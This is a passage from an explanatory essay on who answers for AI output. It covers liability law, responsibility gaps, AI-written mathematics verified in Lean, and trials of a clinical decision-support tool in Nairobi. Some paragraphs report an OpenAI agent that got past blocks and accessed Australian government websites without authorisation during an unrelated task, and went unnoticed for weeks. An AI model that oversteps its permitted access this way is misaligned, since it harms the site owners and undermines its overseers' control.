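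A reporting duty needs carefully set penalties, because a company that reports a breach may be punished for it while one that stays silent may escape. If the authorities discovered only one in 20 hidden breaches, a company that cared only about fines would report a breach only if the fine for hiding it was more than 20 times the fine for the breach. HeadTopics reports that the government expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time, which would give them more reason to report.

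### New liability rules in Europe and California

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law. The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective system can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless, but must still show that the defect caused the harm.

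The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss or a damaged reputation. It could help a patient injured by faulty medical software, but it would not help a European traveller who, like Moffatt, had only overpaid for a flight, or a European radio host in Walters's position.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. In some cases, it would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so such claims depend on each country's existing rules.

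Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The law would rule out the argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making, but it would not have changed the result in Walters's case, because OpenAI won on what readers could reasonably believe and on its own conduct.

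### A legal duty to tell the truth

None of these rules does much about slightly wrong answers that do each reader little harm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call such output "careless speech", meaning it is plausible and confident but contains factual mistakes, oversimplifications, misleading references or bias. They worry more about small errors that gradually degrade what people know than about spectacular fabrications. A chatbot that accepts £25,000 as the ISA allowance may mislead thousands of savers, but few will lose enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

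Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for existing duties to tell the truth and found only limited ones, mostly for particular professions, sectors or state institutions. They think the most promising precedent is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, the phrases a search engine offers to complete a query. Like a chatbot's answers, those suggestions came from software rather than an employee.

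Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech, which would apply to companies that provide general-purpose models and those that build commercial products from them. The companies would have to align their models better with reliable sources and draw on a wider, more representative range of such sources. They want open, democratic processes to guide this work, so that a handful of companies don't decide what counts as true.

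This duty would deal with harm that no single victim has a reason to sue over, but it would be hard to enforce. Wachter and colleagues themselves say that the harm is hard to measure. A regulator could start with questions that have agreed answers and require a company to publish how often its chatbot gets them wrong and how often it declines to answer. Tests that deduct points for wrong answers already measure something similar. Oversimplified answers about history or economics would be much harder to judge, and a company that feared penalties for them might make its chatbot too cautious to be useful.

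### When nobody seems to be responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias believed that nobody has enough control over learning machines to take responsibility for them. If neither a machine's maker nor its operator could predict what it would do, he thought it unfair to blame either. He called the result a "responsibility gap" and thought that new laws could not fully solve the problem.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers can reply they warned the army that it might choose unexpected targets. The commander who sent it did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, so he concluded using these weapons would be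 unethical.

OpenAI was responsible for the Medicare breach even if it could not have predicted that particular failure. Nobody at the company told the agent to break into a government website, and someone who set it a question about skin medicines had little reason to expect that it would. But OpenAI chose to run an experimental model with fewer safeguards, on tasks that brought it into contact with live websites, and failed to notice the breach for weeks. Its later use of real-time alarms suggests that it could have supervised the model better.

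Some of the gap remains, because poor supervision is a lesser wrong than breaking in. A person who deliberately got past the same blocks might have committed a crime, whereas OpenAI was careless. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would make such carelessness a crime in some cases. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

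If a company took every reasonable precaution and its agent still did harm, there might be nobody to blame. The law could still make the company compensate the victims without finding it at fault, as Europe's product liability rules do. Sparrow's gap is therefore more serious for war crimes, where people want to find someone who deserves the blame, than for an overpaid air fare.

Moffatt's case involves hardly any responsibility gap, because Air Canada could have simply asked its chatbot about refunds and found that the answer contradicted its website.

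### Whether a chatbot can speak for a company

Even a company that pays for its chatbot's mistakes may not have committed itself to what the chatbot said. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots create a distinct responsibility gap because they produce what look like assertions and promises, but it is unclear who has taken on the commitments that go with them.

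One answer is that the chatbot speaks for its owner, as the girl in Philip Nickel's example spoke for her father when she asked for flour. Löhr argues that treating chatbots as proxies cannot close the gap, because the commitments belong to the particular exchange between speaker and hearer, so responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak, and people are mistaken about what chatbot output is, or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

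The Air Canada case looks like a counterexample. Moffatt asked about the airline's own policy on its website, and the airline could grant the refund. The tribunal set damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, so Moffatt got roughly what the chatbot had offered.

Löhr could reply that the tribunal ruled for Moffatt because Air Canada had been careless, not because it had broken a promise. If the airline had tested the chatbot thoroughly and it had still given this one wrong answer, Moffatt might have lost, although "But you told me" would have been just as fair a complaint. Being careful when making a promise doesn't usually excuse breaking it.

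The reply is right about the ruling, but it doesn't show that a company can never stand in for the speaker. An airline could announce that it will honour any fare or refund its chatbot offers, and customers could then hold it to that whether or not it had been careless. Shops already let employees make commitments the owner has never heard. The airline would be taking a risk, but it could limit that by restricting what the chatbot may offer.

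OpenAI could hardly make the same announcement about everything ChatGPT produces. It had no view about whether anyone had accused Mark Walters of embezzlement, and nobody at the company had read the answer before the journalist did. Löhr's objection to the proxy view is much stronger here. The answer did the journalist little harm because he treated it as something to check rather than as anybody's word. Walters's complaint was different, because nobody had made a commitment to him. He wanted protection for his reputation, which defamation law can provide without settling whether ChatGPT speaks.

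Holding the chatbot responsible too would do little for these people, as its apologies show. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) report telling Microsoft's Copilot that one of its wrong answers had cost them $130. It replied that it was "really sorry" and wanted to help make things right. They argue that such apologies are empty because a serious apology normally comes from someone who accepts responsibility for the wrong and commits to repairing the harm and not repeating the wrong, and a chatbot can do none of this.

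OpenAI apologised to Australia in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it had responded badly. It also promised changes. The apology may not have expressed remorse as a person's would, since it is doubtful that a company feels anything, but Australians can judge it by whether OpenAI tells them about the next breach within days.

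## Research papers and proofs written by AI

When readers find an error in a scientific paper, they raise it with the authors. Because authors are expected to answer, journals refuse to list an AI system as an author, however much of the paper it wrote.

### What authors are accountable for

Many medical journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. A chatbot may do much of the research and draft every word, but the ICMJE says chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work".

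Much of this responsibility begins after publication. One author has to stay available to answer criticism and to supply data if the journal asks for it. If the criticism is right, the authors correct or retract the paper.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) holds that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It adds that they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright because they are not legal entities. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, says in its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* that "AI is a tool and cannot be held accountable."

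These rules would exclude even Roy's infallible AI. That is easier to defend for a research paper than for the ISA limit, because readers of a paper often need something only the researchers have, such as the raw data or the reason they left out some patients. A chatbot will answer questions about a paper at any hour, but it has no memory of the work unless somebody kept a record, and it has no authority to retract anything.

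Applied strictly, the rules could also leave a paper with no author. If an AI system did nearly all the research, the person who typed in the question and approved the result may not have contributed enough to be an author either. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) forbids researchers to present AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as their own, or to have a model produce the core reasoning without disclosing it. The policy depends on honest disclosure, but RheumNow (2026), a news site for rheumatologists, notes reports that very few authors disclose their use of AI. Robert Braun, a researcher, wants authors to specify where AI shaped each person's contribution, because readers learn too little from a statement that "AI was used" (IHS, *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*).

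### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule against AI authorship by requiring an AI system to be the first author of each paper. People could be co-authors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose authors submitted a paper there, describes it as the first venue to require AI authorship.

Three language models reviewed the 253 complete submissions to Agents4Science, human experts reviewed the 79 that scored best, and the organisers accepted 48 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage, from hypothesis to writing, in about 23% of the submissions and about 15% of the accepted papers. The organisers therefore accepted roughly one in eight of these almost wholly automated papers, compared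 with about one in five of the rest.

The AI reviewers disagreed widely. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. Gemini's review called one submission a "groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its experiments were unfinished or its results cherry-picked. On the papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7. Only papers with a high average score from the models reached a human reviewer, so these figures don't show how many good papers the models rejected.

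The organisers also ran software that searched the web for each paper's references. It found every reference for only 111 papers, or 44%. Some of the unmatched references may have been real but hard to find. Still, one team of authors complained that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related" to the subject. Human co-authors presented the 14 highlighted papers.

Journals that insist on human authors receive invented references too. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn papers, reported in November that Springer Nature had flagged a paper for citing an article attributed to the site's co-founder, who never wrote it. The same week's news included a report that a conference on research integrity had received AI-generated abstracts. Like the lawyers whom courts have fined for citing invented cases, researchers who cite invented articles have reputations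 to lose and could have checked their citations.

Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication, is not designed to catch such errors. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A conference could catch many invented references by running software like Agents4Science's on every submission, which would probably achieve more than reminding authors that they are responsible.

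### How a computer checks a proof

A program that looks up references can confirm that a cited article exists, but not that it supports the paper's argument. In mathematics, a program can check the proof itself.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

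Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. The writer states a theorem and supplies a proof, which a small program called the kernel accepts only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and results already proved. The writer's style and reputation don't affect the result, so persuasive writing can't get a faulty proof accepted, whereas a chatbot can use it to get a good mark from a human rater.

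The kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone translating it into Lean writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Any even number 2k is the sum of 1 and 2k − 1, which are both odd, so the proof takes one line. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the statement it proves is trivial.

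Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. They don't have to read the proof, which saves a lot of work if the statement fills a page and the proof fills 500. They should also check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom or leave a step blank, but Lean can list a proof's assumptions automatically. The definitions are harder to check because in advanced mathematics they can be long and easy to get slightly wrong.

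For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model that found the proofs also translated them into Lean. This doesn't weaken the kernel's check of the steps, but a model that has misunderstood a problem may well repeat the misunderstanding in both the paper and the formal statement.

The Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution and a Lean proof for a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem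 may be correct, but no computer has checked the argument in the paper.

### How mathematicians have judged the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, and that the company revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites the company's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

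OpenAI did what journals require of an author. It attached a note explaining the gap to each withdrawn manuscript and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. But it also described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, which is a weaker commitment than authors normally make when they publish a proof.

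Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

The failures matter because the company chose its successes from about 4,000 attempts. Suppose the model solved 300 of the problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 apparent solutions, or about one in five, would be wrong. Lean would reject all 74 if the formal statements were right. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect how much we can trust a result that Lean has checked, but it always affects how much we can trust the record of a forecaster picked from hundreds.

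Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory. According to Infobae, he told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend, of Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified results first. That would have spared mathematicians a lot of work, since OpenAI can produce an unverified manuscript much faster than anyone can check it.

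Many of the papers are also very hard to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician for Information Age, quotes a colleague who tried to read one on a favourite problem of his. He said that if a journal had sent it to him as an editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

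The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. He is fairly sure the proof is right because it has a Lean certificate. But he writes that hardly anyone yet understands any of the new proofs, and Moshkovitz compared this one to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Mathematicians can now use the theorem, but they also read proofs to learn methods that might work elsewhere, and they can't learn these from a certificate.

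For some later results, OpenAI asked well-known experts to examine the work. One of these results contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the experts, who include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, stressed in an open letter that their involvement did not certify the result. The day before, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised companies not to choose who sees results first, partly because a company can gain credibility from the reputations of the people it chooses. This risk seems greater when others cannot examine the work themselves. OpenAI says its model has also proved a major result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, but the 1,147-page proof is with a committee of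 five physicists, who have said that before releasing it they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

### Research that no program can mark

Unlike a theorem, which is either proved or not, most research questions have no clear test for whether someone has answered them. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two questions of this kind. Each was the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not have learned the answer in training or found it online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

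An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions. One was about the personalities that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments, and web access. It could also use several AI tools to review its drafts.

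The agents surveyed earlier research, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults on rented computers, and produced complete papers. They needed very little help. The researchers fixed one software bug that the agents couldn't get past, gave them an extra day, and asked them to rewrite papers that were nearly unreadable.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personalities, found its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had tested five personality traits that appeared to be hand-picked, and had used a small amount of training data with little justification. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, called its main conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had found that a few warning signs inside the model didn't work, and concluded that no such sign would.

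Both agents started with sensible ideas similar to the authors' own but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The AI reviewers noticed many of the problems the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

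A researcher whose career depended on the paper would plausibly have used the remaining time and money, as the deterrence argument suggests. But a second system, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about tables, spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and made similar mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had cheated, as someone with nothing to lose might, by hiding or misrepresenting experiments to make their results look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce every result, but they lacked judgement about which experiments would answer the question.

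Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The comparison with mathematics is also unfair to the agents. OpenAI used a different, unreleased model for mathematics and could select its successes from about 4,000 problems, while the agents had to submit a paper on each question whether or not they had found anything. A newer agent may do much better, but somebody would still have to judge its papers, because no equivalent of Lean exists for checking them.

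### When a checker can replace an author

The ICMJE wants authors to be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. If a theorem has a Lean proof, the kernel's check can replace most of the author's responsibility for accuracy. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should, the proof is just as good even if its author is careless, dishonest, anonymous or an AI.

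A proof checker's kernel cannot determine where the ideas in a proof came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. A proof is valid even if somebody stole the idea for it, so only people who can be questioned about how the work came about can settle such a dispute.

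In experimental research, even accuracy depends on things that a program cannot check from the paper. Rerunning the code from the study of personalities could reproduce the numbers, but it would not show whether five other traits would have given a different answer. Readers of laboratory or clinical research also have to take someone's word that the measurements took place, which is the kind of assurance Moran described. If the patients never existed, those readers have been wronged as well as misinformed.

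Researchers can reduce how much they have to vouch for by publishing their choice of data and method of analysis before they see any results. A program can later check whether they followed that plan, but someone still has to defend the plan itself.

This person needs to understand the choices, and having a reputation to lose is no substitute for that. An author who signs an agent's paper without knowing why the agent tested those five traits can be blamed for the paper but cannot answer a critic's questions about it. She could find out by reading the agent's records or repeating parts of the work, though that may take days. With a Lean proof, she might need to vouch only for a page or two of definitions and the credit given to earlier work.

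## A language model that checks clinicians' decisions in Nairobi

A patient's later health may show that a diagnosis was wrong, though no program can check a diagnosis as Lean checks a proof. Researchers in Nairobi have used patients' later health to test a language model that looks for clinicians' mistakes during the visit. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant, which she "would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect.

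Njeri is a clinical officer. Clinical officers study for three years, practise under supervision for another, and then provide much of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask. The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics that handles more than 1,000 visits a day.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. The clinician types her notes into an electronic record. Whenever she leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends her notes so far and a summary of local guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within three seconds. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before going on, though she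 can leave her decision unchanged. So every decision remains with the clinician, who, unlike the model, could lose her job and registration over a mistake.

### The study by Penda and OpenAI

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990 visits, add up to 39,579.

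To find out how often clinicians made mistakes, 108 physicians read anonymised notes from 5,666 of the visits. They didn't know the study was about an AI tool. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The results cover seven weeks from the start of March.

| Kind of error | Relative fall with AI Consult | 95% range | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
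| Taking the history | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error, with an agreement score of 0.22, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement of this kind is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

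A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer looks careless in the notes, even if the patient got the right medicine.

Patients reported little difference. Penda phoned them eight days later and reached fewer than 40%. Among those reached, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' opinions can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

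The tool did less for diagnosis and treatment before Penda's managers began coaching clinicians to use it. In the first month, errors in taking histories and choosing tests were already 17% and 14% lower with the tool, but diagnostic errors were only 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower, and both of these smaller differences could have been due to chance. Penda then made the alerts faster and more reliable, and managers began coaching clinicians who ignored them. Managers also told each clinician how often she left a red alert unresolved and how she ranked among her colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%. These changes came close together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from clinicians having to answer for ignored alerts. The ranking also rewards clinicians for resolving the model's alerts, which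 is not always the same as treating the patient well.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who judged the visits and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The results may still be correct, but a trial with less involvement from the developer should count for more.

### What happened to patients in the later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an almost identical tool in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

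The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, then phoned their patients after three and 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

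Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the true effect could plausibly be anything from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the tool improved patients' outcomes. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate but not a modest improvement.

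The family physicians also read the notes from 2,000 visits, and they rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, relies on this finding. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement in ratings may reflect text the model wrote. Clinicians with the tool did no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or at diagnosing high blood pressure.

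Clinicians often disregarded good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. That may be one reason patients benefited so little, if at all.

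### Cancers that screening missed

Two weeks is too short to reveal many mistakes. A missed heart defect, for example, could take years to cause obvious trouble. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, followed patients for much longer. Its AI, which is not a language model, gives each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a risk score and marks suspicious areas.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, the risk score determined whether one or two read each mammogram, which cut their reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The danger was that a single reader might miss more cancers.

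The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these cancers grow after the scan, so screening did not miss all of them. But a screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers, however anyone judged the readings at the time.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 (82 cases), and women screened without it had 1.76 (93 cases). The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than the rate without it. The researchers set out to show that it was no more than 20% higher, and they narrowly succeeded. The difference of 11 cases could easily be due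 to chance, although Lund University used the headline "fewer missed cancer cases".

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers found by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. These percentages imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers were found afterwards. Radiologists might have found some of the remaining 65 extra cancers at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

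MASAI is good evidence for London's view that verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation. A hospital can see that the method worked about as well with much less labour, even if nobody can explain why a particular scan scored highly. But the results came out in January 2026, about three years after the last scans, so a hospital may now be buying a newer version than the one tested.

### How far to rely on AI Consult

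Penda's clinicians have good reason to recheck a decision when they see a red alert, since the panel considered so few of these alerts unsafe. A green result is less reassuring, because in the earlier study the physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the final colour for treatment was green.

Neither study supports letting the model treat patients without a clinician, because neither tested that. The studies also don't rule out rare harm. The trial's reviewers linked no serious harm to AI Consult among 4,693 patients. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about one patient in 1,560, or about 250 cases among Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

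Both studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. Penda designed AI Consult to switch models easily, and a newer one would probably give better advice. But someone would have to check that its red alerts were still right, and few enough that clinicians kept reading them.

### Accepting wrong advice

Clinicians can protect patients from a model's mistakes only if they notice those mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, can keep them from noticing. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for one group, whose diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse than the other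 group's.

*From model failure to system harm* cites a larger experiment with 457 clinicians, in which advice from a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians images meant to explain the AI's advice didn't significantly reduce this loss. People also defer more to a machine when its advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The summary of a long trial that the New Mexico lawyer relied on was also hard to check.

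Warnings about a model's reliability can help physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on assessments by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But if the three models had made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light might have made physicians more confident in it.

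AI Consult may cause less automation bias than a chatbot because the clinician writes down her own diagnosis before she sees the model's feedback on it. The trial in Kenya suggests that clinicians there more often disregarded good advice than followed bad advice. A manager who pushes them to follow more alerts should also check how often they follow the 4% that are unsafe.

### When the clinician takes the blame

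The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude lost control.

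Clinicians at Penda have much more control than those pilots did, because they examine the patient and can reject any of the model's advice. In the trial they kept full responsibility for their decisions, which is fair if a clinician reads a clear, correct warning and ignores it without a good reason.

It can be unfair in other cases. Korom and colleagues report that an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month of their study. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But red alerts did not yet reliably appear on clinicians' screens, and the software did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them. The low oxygen was a warning in itself, so the clinician may still have made a serious mistake. But someone who read only the log of alerts could wrongly conclude that she had seen the advice and ignored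 it.

*From model failure to system harm* cites an argument that clinicians can provide meaningful oversight only if they have the knowledge to judge the advice, time to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to step in. Penda's clinicians have the authority but may lack the time, since the typical consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes and, in the earlier study, the model responded seven or eight times per visit. If a clinic shows its staff more warnings than they can consider, it shares the blame when they miss one.

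### What a harmed patient is owed

A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat also died during the earlier study. The patient's clinician did not have access to AI Consult, which was running in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them to anyone. It had logged several red alerts that the heart and lungs needed a closer look. Korom and colleagues report that reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had used the tool correctly.

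Penda owes a family in this position an explanation, including that the alerts existed and why nobody saw them. The reason is defensible, because comparing clinicians with and without the tool was the way to find out whether it helped. The clinician has to be part of the conversation too, because the log records what she typed and what the model returned but not why she decided as she did.

When the harm can be repaired, the patient is owed further treatment and compensation. A claim could involve the clinician, Penda and OpenAI, and companies often dispute their liability for an AI system's actions. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Penda could avoid a long dispute by compensating patients without waiting to establish who was at fault. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost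 $0.04. If that held for 400,000 visits a year, the difference would be $44,000, which could start a compensation fund if the tool's other costs didn't use it up.

The patient is also owed a change in practice that makes the same thing less likely to happen to someone else. Penda's staff can report any safety concern, and a clinical team reviews the reports. Penda also made the alerts more reliable and began recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, and neither change required punishing anyone.

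Some mistakes call for a change to the model's instructions. In one case, AI Consult gave no warning about a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Penda could add an example of this mistake to the instructions, then run the new version on thousands of past visits to see whether it catches similar mistakes and how many false alarms it adds.
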